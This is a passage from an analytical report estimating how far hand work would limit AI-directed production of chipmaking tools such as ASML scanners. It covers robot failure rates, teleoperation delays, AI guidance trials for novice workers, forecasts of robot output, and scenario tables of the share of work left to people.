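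Another option is a separate AI model that inspects the scene after each step. *Recova* (2026) describes one that compares camera images from before and after a task, and typically takes about five seconds to determine whether the robot has finished. Checking 500 steps this way would add about 42 minutes, which is trivial for a job on a scanner. But the model is too slow to prevent damage. It takes about 4.5 seconds to detect that a robot is in trouble, and an arm moving at 20 mm per second travels 90 mm in that time, so the robot still needs a fast force limit to protect the parts.

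The robot itself can also fail unnoticed. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes a help-desk robot whose software froze mid-conversation while its arms kept moving. Nobody was watching, and when its minder returned hours later, the joints were overheating.

Reliable public figures for the cost of such failures are scarce. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, found no peer-reviewed study of the economics of dexterous robots, and toolmakers seldom publish the prices of their parts. Labour and downtime still allow a rough estimate. If a technician costs €60 an hour and needs ten minutes to retrieve a dropped screw, the failure costs €10. If a loose bolt stops a scanner for 12 hours some weeks after delivery, it costs

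12 × 60 × €2,000 = €1.44 million

at the figure used earlier for a stopped scanner. The true cost would be lower in a fab with spare capacity, and higher if the bolt damaged something.

With costs this far apart, a success rate is a poor guide to which robot to buy. A robot that fails at 1% of steps but always detects the failure would have an average of five failures over 500 steps, costing €50. A robot that fails at only one step in 10,000 but never detects it would leave an average of 0.05 faults per job, at an expected cost of €72,000. Even if final tests caught 95% of those faults, the expected cost of the rest would be €3,600.

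The same arithmetic justifies a lot of checking. A one-minute inspection costs €1 in labour, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a 12-hour stoppage by one in 1.4 million. Torque records from powered screwdrivers provide some of this checking at almost no cost, but they can't reveal a bolt that works loose later.

A silent failure in an etcher can also spoil wafers. If a badly seated ring goes unnoticed for a week in a chamber that handles 20 wafers an hour, more than 3,000 wafers pass through the chamber. Fabs measure samples of their wafers partly to catch such faults much sooner.

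Damage is hardest to avoid while a robot is learning. When Facet-0 practised inserting memory modules, it exceeded the force limit in 5% of its attempts, compared with 20% and 90% for two other ways of adapting a policy. That rate is good for a memory module but would be far too high for a part that takes months to replace.

### Finding out why a module misses its specification

Sometimes a finished module fails its test even though every step appeared to succeed. A stage might vibrate slightly too much because of a loose bolt, a stiff cable, a worn bearing, a badly tuned controller or a faulty sensor. ASML expects the people who build its scanners to find the cause.

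Part of this work is reasoning about what the possible causes are, how likely each one is, and which test would distinguish between them. If there are 16 equally likely causes and each test rules out half of those that remain, four tests are enough. Checking the causes one by one would take eight or nine tests on average. If each test takes three hours because the module has to be set up and reach a steady temperature, choosing tests well cuts the average time from about 25 hours to 12.

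Current AI models may well be able to do that reasoning, especially if they have the drawings, the test data and a record of the forces at every joint. Such a record would be an advantage over hand assembly, because an odd torque reading at one bolt could point to the cause. But even a model that reasoned perfectly would have to wait 12 hours for the tests, and a person or robot would have to attach the sensors, swap the cables and tighten the suspect bolts.

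Intermittent faults take even longer. If a fault appears in one test run out of ten, engineers need 29 clean runs after a repair to be 95% confident that it is gone. If each run takes three hours, that is 87 hours of testing, regardless of how good the diagnosis was.

Rework adds new risks. If reaching a faulty part means undoing 40 assembly steps, the robot then has to repeat them, for 80 steps in total. With a 99% success rate per step, it would complete all 80 without a failure only 45% of the time, and with 99.9%, 92% of the time. This is a good reason to test each small unit before the next part covers it, even though that means more tests in total.

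There is little public evidence of AI troubleshooting on real equipment. The closest case in optics is the robot built by Choi and colleagues, which restored a laser after they moved its lens or turned its mirror screws. In effect, it had to correct known kinds of misalignment, whereas a technician with a faulty module starts without knowing which part is causing the fault. When a test machine failed to close its door, AgiBot's robots sensibly reported the problem and worked at other stations until the machine was running again, which required no diagnosis. A person still had to separate two tablets that had ended up stacked together.

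Tokyo Electron plans to include fault diagnosis in its Epsira programme, which could eventually provide better evidence. A useful trial would give an AI system and experienced engineers the same faulty modules, then compare how many tests each ran, how many hours of rework each needed and how often their repairs lasted.

### Remote takeover

When a robot can't recover by itself, a person can take over by teleoperation. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) lists three situations in which its developers had to step in: the robot had hit something, was repeating a motion without making progress, or had disturbed the scene too much to continue. A remote operator can often deal with the first two by moving the arm clear and restarting the step.

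Fine work is difficult when an operator controls the robot from far away. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip between the Netherlands and Taiwan takes at least 0.1 seconds. Video processing and indirect routes might raise the delay to 0.25 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 20 mm per second would travel 5 mm after touching something before the operator's response reached it. To keep that distance below 0.1 mm, the operator would have to slow the arm to 0.4 mm per second, or move it in small steps and wait after each one.

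The same problem can affect a policy that runs in a distant data centre. In the 96-robot run, most messages carrying motions back to the robots took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including time spent waiting for the computer. In either case, the robot needs a local controller that yields to contact immediately.

Operators also lose most of their sense of touch. Motors in the hand controller can reproduce the contact forces, but with a long delay the operator pushes against an outdated force, and the arm can start to oscillate. Without force feedback, the operator has to judge contact from video. The remote work at JET showed that operators are slower than people working by hand even when they can feel the forces.

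A remote operator may be no better than the robot at making the movements. In the fleet experiments, the final policies succeeded more often than human teleoperators on all five tasks, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Facet-0 completed its assembly tasks 40% faster than an expert teleoperator. People are therefore probably more useful for deciding what to do, such as whether to discard a scratched part or try a different order, while the robot carries out the motion.

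The number of robots that one person can supervise depends on how often they need help and for how long:

robots per person = b/(λt)

Here λ is the number of interventions each robot needs per hour, t is the length of each intervention in hours, and b is the share of the person's time that can go to interventions. That share has to be well below 1, or robots will often wait for help. With b at 0.5 and one minute per intervention, a person could supervise only one robot like Tommoro Robotics' humanoid, which needed help 26 times an hour. The survey of robot hands proposes a target of at most about one takeover an hour for a robot in a commercial kitchen. With the same b and two minutes per takeover, one person could supervise 15 such robots.

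A takeover inside a chipmaking tool would probably take longer, because the operator has to work out what the robot has already done and what it might have damaged. If each robot needed one 20-minute takeover an hour, a person could oversee only one or two robots. A shared fault could also stop several robots at once, leaving most of them waiting for the operator.

Some problems can't be solved remotely. If a cable has slipped behind a frame, or a robot has broken down with its arm inside the chamber, a technician has to go in. The fab therefore has to keep people who can do the job by hand, and they will get less practice as the robots improve. If robots completed 95% of the work, a technician who used to service 40 chambers a year would service only the two difficult ones.

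## Would hand work still limit AI-directed toolmaking?

Suppose AI systems did all the engineering for chipmaking tools, from design to the analysis of test data. Someone would still have to fit the parts, connect the hoses and reach into the chamber when a robot breaks down. If too few people could do that, hand work would limit how many tools the industry could make. The argument has four premises:

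1. More tools need more assembly, alignment and servicing.
2. Robots cannot do some of this work.
3. The people who can do it are scarce and slow to train.
4. Designers cannot remove the work from the tools in time.

If all four premises hold, labour limits output even if AI does the engineering. Each is likely to weaken over the years, so the argument is mostly about how tight the limit would be and how long it would last.

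### How strong the premises are

Building more tools takes more work, but probably not proportionally more. The engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. If scanners followed the same curve, three doublings would cut the hours per scanner to 51% of the original figure (0.8³), without any robots. Chipmakers also care more about wafer output than the number of machines. If AI engineers raised a High-NA scanner's speed from 175 wafers an hour to 350, each hour of assembly would support twice as many chips, unless the faster machine was harder to build.

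There is good evidence that, as of late 2026, robots cannot do some of the work. They still struggle with thick cables, and there is little public evidence that they can trace unknown faults. This is much weaker evidence about what future robots will be able to do, because failures among Xiaomi's factory robots fell about fivefold in four months, and AI systems able to engineer a scanner could presumably also design better grippers and simulations.

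The shortage of skilled workers limits how fast the workforce can grow, but it doesn't fix its size. ASML wants years of fine-mechanics experience for some jobs, but its entry-level requirements are much lower, so the harder limit may be the number of experienced workers available to teach. If each one trains one newcomer at a time, the workforce can double every year with one-year training, or grow by about 26% a year with three-year training. Teaching also takes time away from production.

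Chipmakers forecast that automating maintenance will take more than eight years, which supports the last premise. Requalification also takes machine time, however quickly an AI designs a new part. But old tools matter less when output grows quickly. At constant output, Lam would need many years to make most of its installed chambers robot-ready. If output doubled every year, seven-eighths of all the tools ever made would be less than three years old, so a new design would soon make up most of the installed base.

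### How far output could rise

Let W be the hours of hand work available each year and T the hours each tool needs today. The industry can make W/T tools a year. If robots take over everything except a share h of those hours, each tool needs only hT hours from people, and output can rise to W/(hT). The increase is at most

(W/(hT)) / (W/T) = 1/h

With a fixed workforce, output can rise to at most five times its current level if 20% of the hours stay manual, and to twenty times if 5% do. Cutting the manual share from 20% to 4% multiplies this limit by five, as much as cutting it from 100% to 20% did. Automating the last awkward jobs, such as seating an O-ring or tracing an intermittent fault, can therefore multiply the limit by as much as automating all the easy ones.

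The share of work left to people has to include any work the robots create. If 5% of the original hours stay manual and people spend another 5% supervising and repairing robots, the limit falls from twenty times to ten.

It also has to include servicing. Suppose a scanner takes 20 person-years to build and install, then one person-year of service in each of the next 20 years. Half of its 40 person-years of labour comes after installation. If robots left 5% of the building and 40% of the servicing to people, the manual share would be

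(0.05 × 20 + 0.40 × 20)/40 = 22.5%

and output could rise 4.4 times. It could rise further for a few years, because the service work arrives later than the assembly work. But an industry that moved its service engineers into assembly could end up selling more machines than it could maintain.

The average manual share can also overstate how much output could grow. Suppose two suppliers have equal workforces and each scanner needs parts from both. If the manual share falls to 10% at one and 50% at the other, the second supplier limits output to twice today's level. If workers could move freely between the two, the average share of 30% would allow 3.3 times. But workers who know one product need time to learn another, so the limit would start near two times and rise as they retrained.

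### Why extra workers may not finish a tool sooner

The formula gives the maximum number of tools per year, but not how long one tool takes. Extra workers may do little to shorten that time, because only a few people fit around a module, many steps have to follow one another, and more hands can't speed up adhesive curing, temperature changes or vacuum pumping.

Factory space connects the two quantities:

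tools under construction = tools finished per year × years per tool

According to TradingView's *Key facts*, an automated summary of Reuters reporting, ASML plans to make about 110 EUV scanners a year by 2028. If each scanner took up a cleanroom place for six months, ASML would need 55 places. If twice as many workers built twice as many scanners, and each still took six months, it would need 110 places.

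Suppose hand work takes up 40% of those six months, and tests, settling and waiting take up the rest. Even if robots did the hand work instantly, each scanner would still take 3.6 months. The 55 places could then produce 183 scanners a year, an increase of two-thirds. The floor space a fast robot frees could therefore be worth more than the wages it saves.

### AI guidance for less experienced workers

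AI could also expand the workforce by guiding newcomers. A headset or screen would show which part to pick up, where it goes and what to check, while software tracked the work by camera. Some of the most relevant controlled trials come from medicine and biology, where people also do unfamiliar, delicate work by hand.

*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (Li, Kreimeier and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most like assembly work. It involved 29 scrub nurses, who prepare and hand over a surgeon's instruments. Each nurse assisted in two parts of a simulated knee replacement, with 25 to 30 instrument components in each. They used a paper manual for one part and, for the other, a headset that labelled the instruments and played an animation of each assembly step. With the headset they finished 21.3% sooner, saving nearly five minutes, and reported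 much less mental effort, but they made about as many errors. The headset mainly helped nurses who had used the instruments fewer than four times, and the benefit disappeared somewhere between four and six uses.

A 21.3% saving in time raises output per worker 1.27-fold (1/0.787). If the same saving applied to all the remaining hand work, a fivefold limit would rise to 6.4-fold. That is probably optimistic for a module builder, who would pass six repetitions within weeks. Guidance should help more with rare jobs, such as replacing a collector mirror or repairing a 30-year-old scanner after the engineers who knew it have retired.

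Studies of factory work support this. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (Chinichian and Palm, 2026) reviews many of them and finds that guidance overlaid on the work reduces both time and errors compared with paper or ordinary screens. Most were small, short laboratory studies, and few measured the output of a whole production line. Chinichian and Palm work for a company in this field, but they openly report the technology's failures. In one test across about 1,600 square metres of factory, commercial tracking systems misjudged their position by an average of 17 metres. Markers on a single tool would avoid most of that error. A bright overlay can also distract people from hazards beside it, which would be a serious problem near an open chamber.

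Ultrasound is a useful comparison for optical alignment, because the operator moves a probe by small amounts while watching a live signal. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight nurses who had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then scanned the hearts of 240 patients while software showed them how to move the probe. Every exam was good enough for the four main assessments, including the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. On the hardest view, however, 78% of the nurses' recordings were good enough for diagnosis, compared with 98% of the experts'. The study was not randomised, and some of its authors came from the software's maker.

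Less preparation and simpler guidance gave a worse result. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, gave 14 novices a ten-minute lecture and ten minutes of practice at scanning the upper right abdomen. The software labelled organs and graded the image. The novices took a median of 85 seconds with the software and 53 without it, and their images were no better. More experienced trainees also slowed down. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices lacked the hand skills to act on the grades. They also describe two earlier randomised trials of AI assistance. In one, 30 medical staff produced better images of the same area but tended to take longer. In the other, 60 army medics did better on two other views but not on the upper right abdomen.

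Telling people how to move doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, a companion study of one heart view, software guidance on improving the image helped experienced trainees but not novices. However, *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, finds evidence of gains for beginners in recent randomised trials of heart ultrasound. The nurses in Trost and colleagues' study had practised much longer than Lenning and colleagues' novices, which may explain part of the difference.

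The largest trial here tested whether general AI models helped novices with weeks of practical work, and its main result was null. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions or human help. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

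Only nine people finished, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. A pooled analysis estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they wanted to watch someone's hands.

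AI models made a clearer difference in computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A new trial of hands-on work might find a larger benefit, because current models are much stronger than those in Hong and colleagues' trial and a toolmaker would supply full instructions and experienced colleagues. On present evidence, though, AI guidance seems more likely to shorten training by weeks or months than to multiply each worker's output several times.

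### The industrial explosion

Two researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expect a far larger effect. *The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) describes how advanced AI could speed up physical production as well as research. In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI designs the products, organises the factories and directs each worker. Hadshar and Davidson think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories that build robots and more factories could double in number about once a year. A later stage depends on machines that build things atom by atom.

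Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the same stages and considers doubling times as short as a week, as well as the limits natural resources might impose.

Given the trials, a tenfold rise from AI-directed labour would be hard to achieve in toolmaking through guidance alone. Most of it would have to come from better designs, better organisation and ordinary automation. With the same workforce working at the same speed, it would require cutting the share of work done by hand to 10%, which is a lot of automation for a stage that relies mainly on manual work.

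The policy researcher David Manheim worries, by contrast, that Hadshar and Davidson may have underestimated this stage. He objects that they assume workers' productivity follows a normal distribution, in which few people are many times better than average. If some workers are far better, AI could raise output much more by teaching everyone their methods. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, replied that the studies he had seen usually find a normal distribution.

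Both could be right about different parts of toolmaking. The best assembler can't tighten a ring of bolts ten times faster than an average one, because the procedure sets much of the pace. But an outstanding engineer might find a fault in two tests when others need ten. Diagnosis is also where AI reasoning should help most.

For the robot stage, the researcher Damon Binder uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the steel, electricity and machinery used to make more machinery. From these, he estimates that an economy could double its equipment about once a year if labour were free, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse, 2026).

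The person who shared Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The analysis is also hard to apply to toolmaking, because input-output tables combine thousands of products into broad industries, so a lathe and a scanner may count as similar machinery. An economy can double its total output of machinery in a year without doubling its output of EUV mirrors. And the calculation assumes free labour, so its result can't settle whether robots will be able to do the work.

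Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that accounts of very fast AI progress tend to assume, without specifying what needs solving, that a superintelligent system could "solve robotics". Progress in robotics depends on data from the physical world as well as on intelligence. Facet-0's need for so many recordings supports this, but the success of Ma and colleagues' simulation-trained policies counts against it.

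*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* is more optimistic, saying that "the bottlenecks look breakable". It treats the speed of progress in robotics as one of the main reasons people disagree about how soon AI will transform the economy. *Toward deep automation* also expects AI to transform production, but rejects the idea that humanoids will simply replace people in factories. Etchers that exchange their own edge rings fit that view, since the exchange needs no dexterous hand.

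### Robot production and prices

Factories already make industrial robots in large numbers. More than 600,000 were installed in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and about 5 million are now in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026).

Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three other estimates, of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who puts China's shipments above 40,000. The definitions of a humanoid or a shipment probably differ between counts.

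The research firm IDC expects humanoid shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. If that is an annual figure and shipments reach 50,000 in 2026, they would then have to roughly double every year. Shipments have recently grown faster than that, but many of the robots work as entertainers or shop guides. AgiBot's tablet-testing line is a better indication of what humanoids can do in a factory, though it involves no precision assembly.

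Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had nearly $300 million in revenue and shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Some of that revenue came from other products and services, so the average price of a humanoid was at most about $31,000. For industrial robots, IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, and The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025) counts 542,000 robots installed in 2024. If both figures cover the same year, the average is also about $31,000, well under a year's pay for an ASML assembler.

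Suppose 100,000 people around the world build and service chipmaking tools by hand, and replacing each one would take three slow robots. The industry would need 300,000 robots, half the industrial robots made in a year. At $31,000 each, they would cost $9.3 billion, less than ASML's sales in a single quarter of 2026. Grippers, sensors, cleanroom versions and engineering could multiply that cost several times, but the industry could still afford it over a few years. At today's scale, the obstacle is therefore that present robots can't do the work, however many the industry buys.

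### Would labour run out first?

In April 2026, ASML's chief executive told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to add capacity, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML sold 113 new lithography systems in the third quarter and was considering raising production in 2028 by more than the planned 30%.

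Something therefore limits scanner output, but these reports don't identify a shortage of assemblers. Mirrors are one possible constraint. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) points to Zeiss's capacity as the limit. According to TradingView's summary, however, ASML denies that its supply chain is holding up deliveries. ASML has an interest in reassuring customers, but its suppliers could also be keeping up with current orders but unable to support much faster growth.

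Factory space could also be the limit. The first phase of ASML's new plant in Eindhoven is due to open only in 2029, and the possible increase on the 110 EUV scanners a year is only about 12. ASML has also paused new orders for 2029 and 2030 while it reassesses capacity and whether its customers will be ready. Their readiness matters because a chipmaker has little use for a scanner until the building for it is finished.

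The tightest constraint sets the output. If ASML had enough mirrors for 130 scanners a year, space for 122 and workers for 150, it would make 122, and hiring would not help. But AI could relax some constraints much faster than others, and each of them has hand work behind it:

| Possible limit | Why it grows slowly | Hand work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Polishing, coating and measuring can take months | Building and maintaining the polishing and measuring machines |
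| Other long-lead parts | Few suppliers, each with suppliers of its own | Assembly and repair at every supplier |
| Factory space | Planning, construction and cleanroom certification | Pipefitting, wiring and installing equipment |
| Test time | Machines must settle and run | Attaching sensors and correcting faults |
| Assembly and service workers | Experienced people must train newcomers | All of it |

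At the growth rates ASML is planning, labour probably wouldn't be the first constraint. A company can train many assemblers in the two or three years it takes to open a new plant. Labour would matter more if growth were much faster, including the labour of people who don't work on scanners. An AI could design a cleanroom in a day, but electricians and pipefitters would still need months to build it, and their work is at least as varied and cramped as a scanner technician's.

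Test time depends least on labour. Engineers may be able to replace some tests with better models of the machine, but adding people or robots won't make a large metal frame reach a steady temperature much faster.

### Three cases

How soon labour would limit toolmaking depends mostly on the share of work done by hand. Toolmakers don't publish a breakdown of their hand work, so the shares in the next table are guesses that factory records could replace. The first column of percentages shows how today's hours are divided among tasks, and the other three show how much of each task people would still do.

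| Work | Share of hours | Today's tools and robots | Robot-ready tools | Human-level dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid assembly and fastening | 35% | 80% | 25% | 2% |
| Alignment and testing | 20% | 80% | 40% | 2% |
| Cables, hoses and seals | 20% | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| Diagnosis and rework | 15% | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Unpacking, moving and cleaning parts | 10% | 75% | 30% | 2% |
| **Manual share, h** | | **84%** | **38%** | **4%** |

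The next table gives the resulting limits and how long a fixed workforce could keep up with two growth rates. One is the 30% that ASML had planned for 2028, repeated every year. The other is the annual doubling in Binder's estimate.

| Case | Highest output | Time at 30% growth | Time at annual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's tools and robots | 1.2 times | 8 months | 3 months |
| Robot-ready tools | 2.6 times | 3.7 years | 1.4 years |
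| Human-level dexterity | 26 times | 12 years | 4.7 years |

With today's tools and robots, hand work would limit AI-directed toolmaking almost at once if toolmakers hired no new workers. But if training took three years, the workforce could grow by 26% a year. Even without robots, that would nearly keep up with 30% annual growth in output, though it would fall far behind if output doubled every year.

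With robot-ready tools, toolmaking output could grow substantially but not explosively, reaching 2.6 times its current level before hand work limited it. If output doubled every year, it would reach that limit in 1.4 years, or in about two years if the workforce also grew by 26% a year. Diagnosis and rework would then make up more than a quarter of the remaining hand work, because docking connectors and captive bolts don't help identify which part is faulty. AI could choose better tests, but somebody would still have to take the module apart. If better tests halved the manual part of diagnosis and rework, the limit would rise only from 2.6 to about 3 times current output.

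The last case assumes robots that match people in dexterity, reliability and cleanliness, so that they can, for example, seat an O-ring without leaving silicone on a mirror. People would then do little beyond dealing with broken robots and unfamiliar faults, and the number of robots would start to matter. If the industry began with 100,000 hand workers, 26 times the output would require robots to do the work of about 2.5 million people. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, the industry would need about 830,000 robots, slightly more than IDC's forecast for 2030. If replacing one person took three robots, it would need 7.5 million, or ten years of production at the forecast rate.

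Toolmakers would also compete with other industries for those robots. But they could outbid most of them, since a $31,000 robot would pay for itself in less than twenty minutes of avoided scanner downtime. The more likely limits would then be the time needed to make mirrors, construct buildings and run tests, which money can't shorten nearly as easily.
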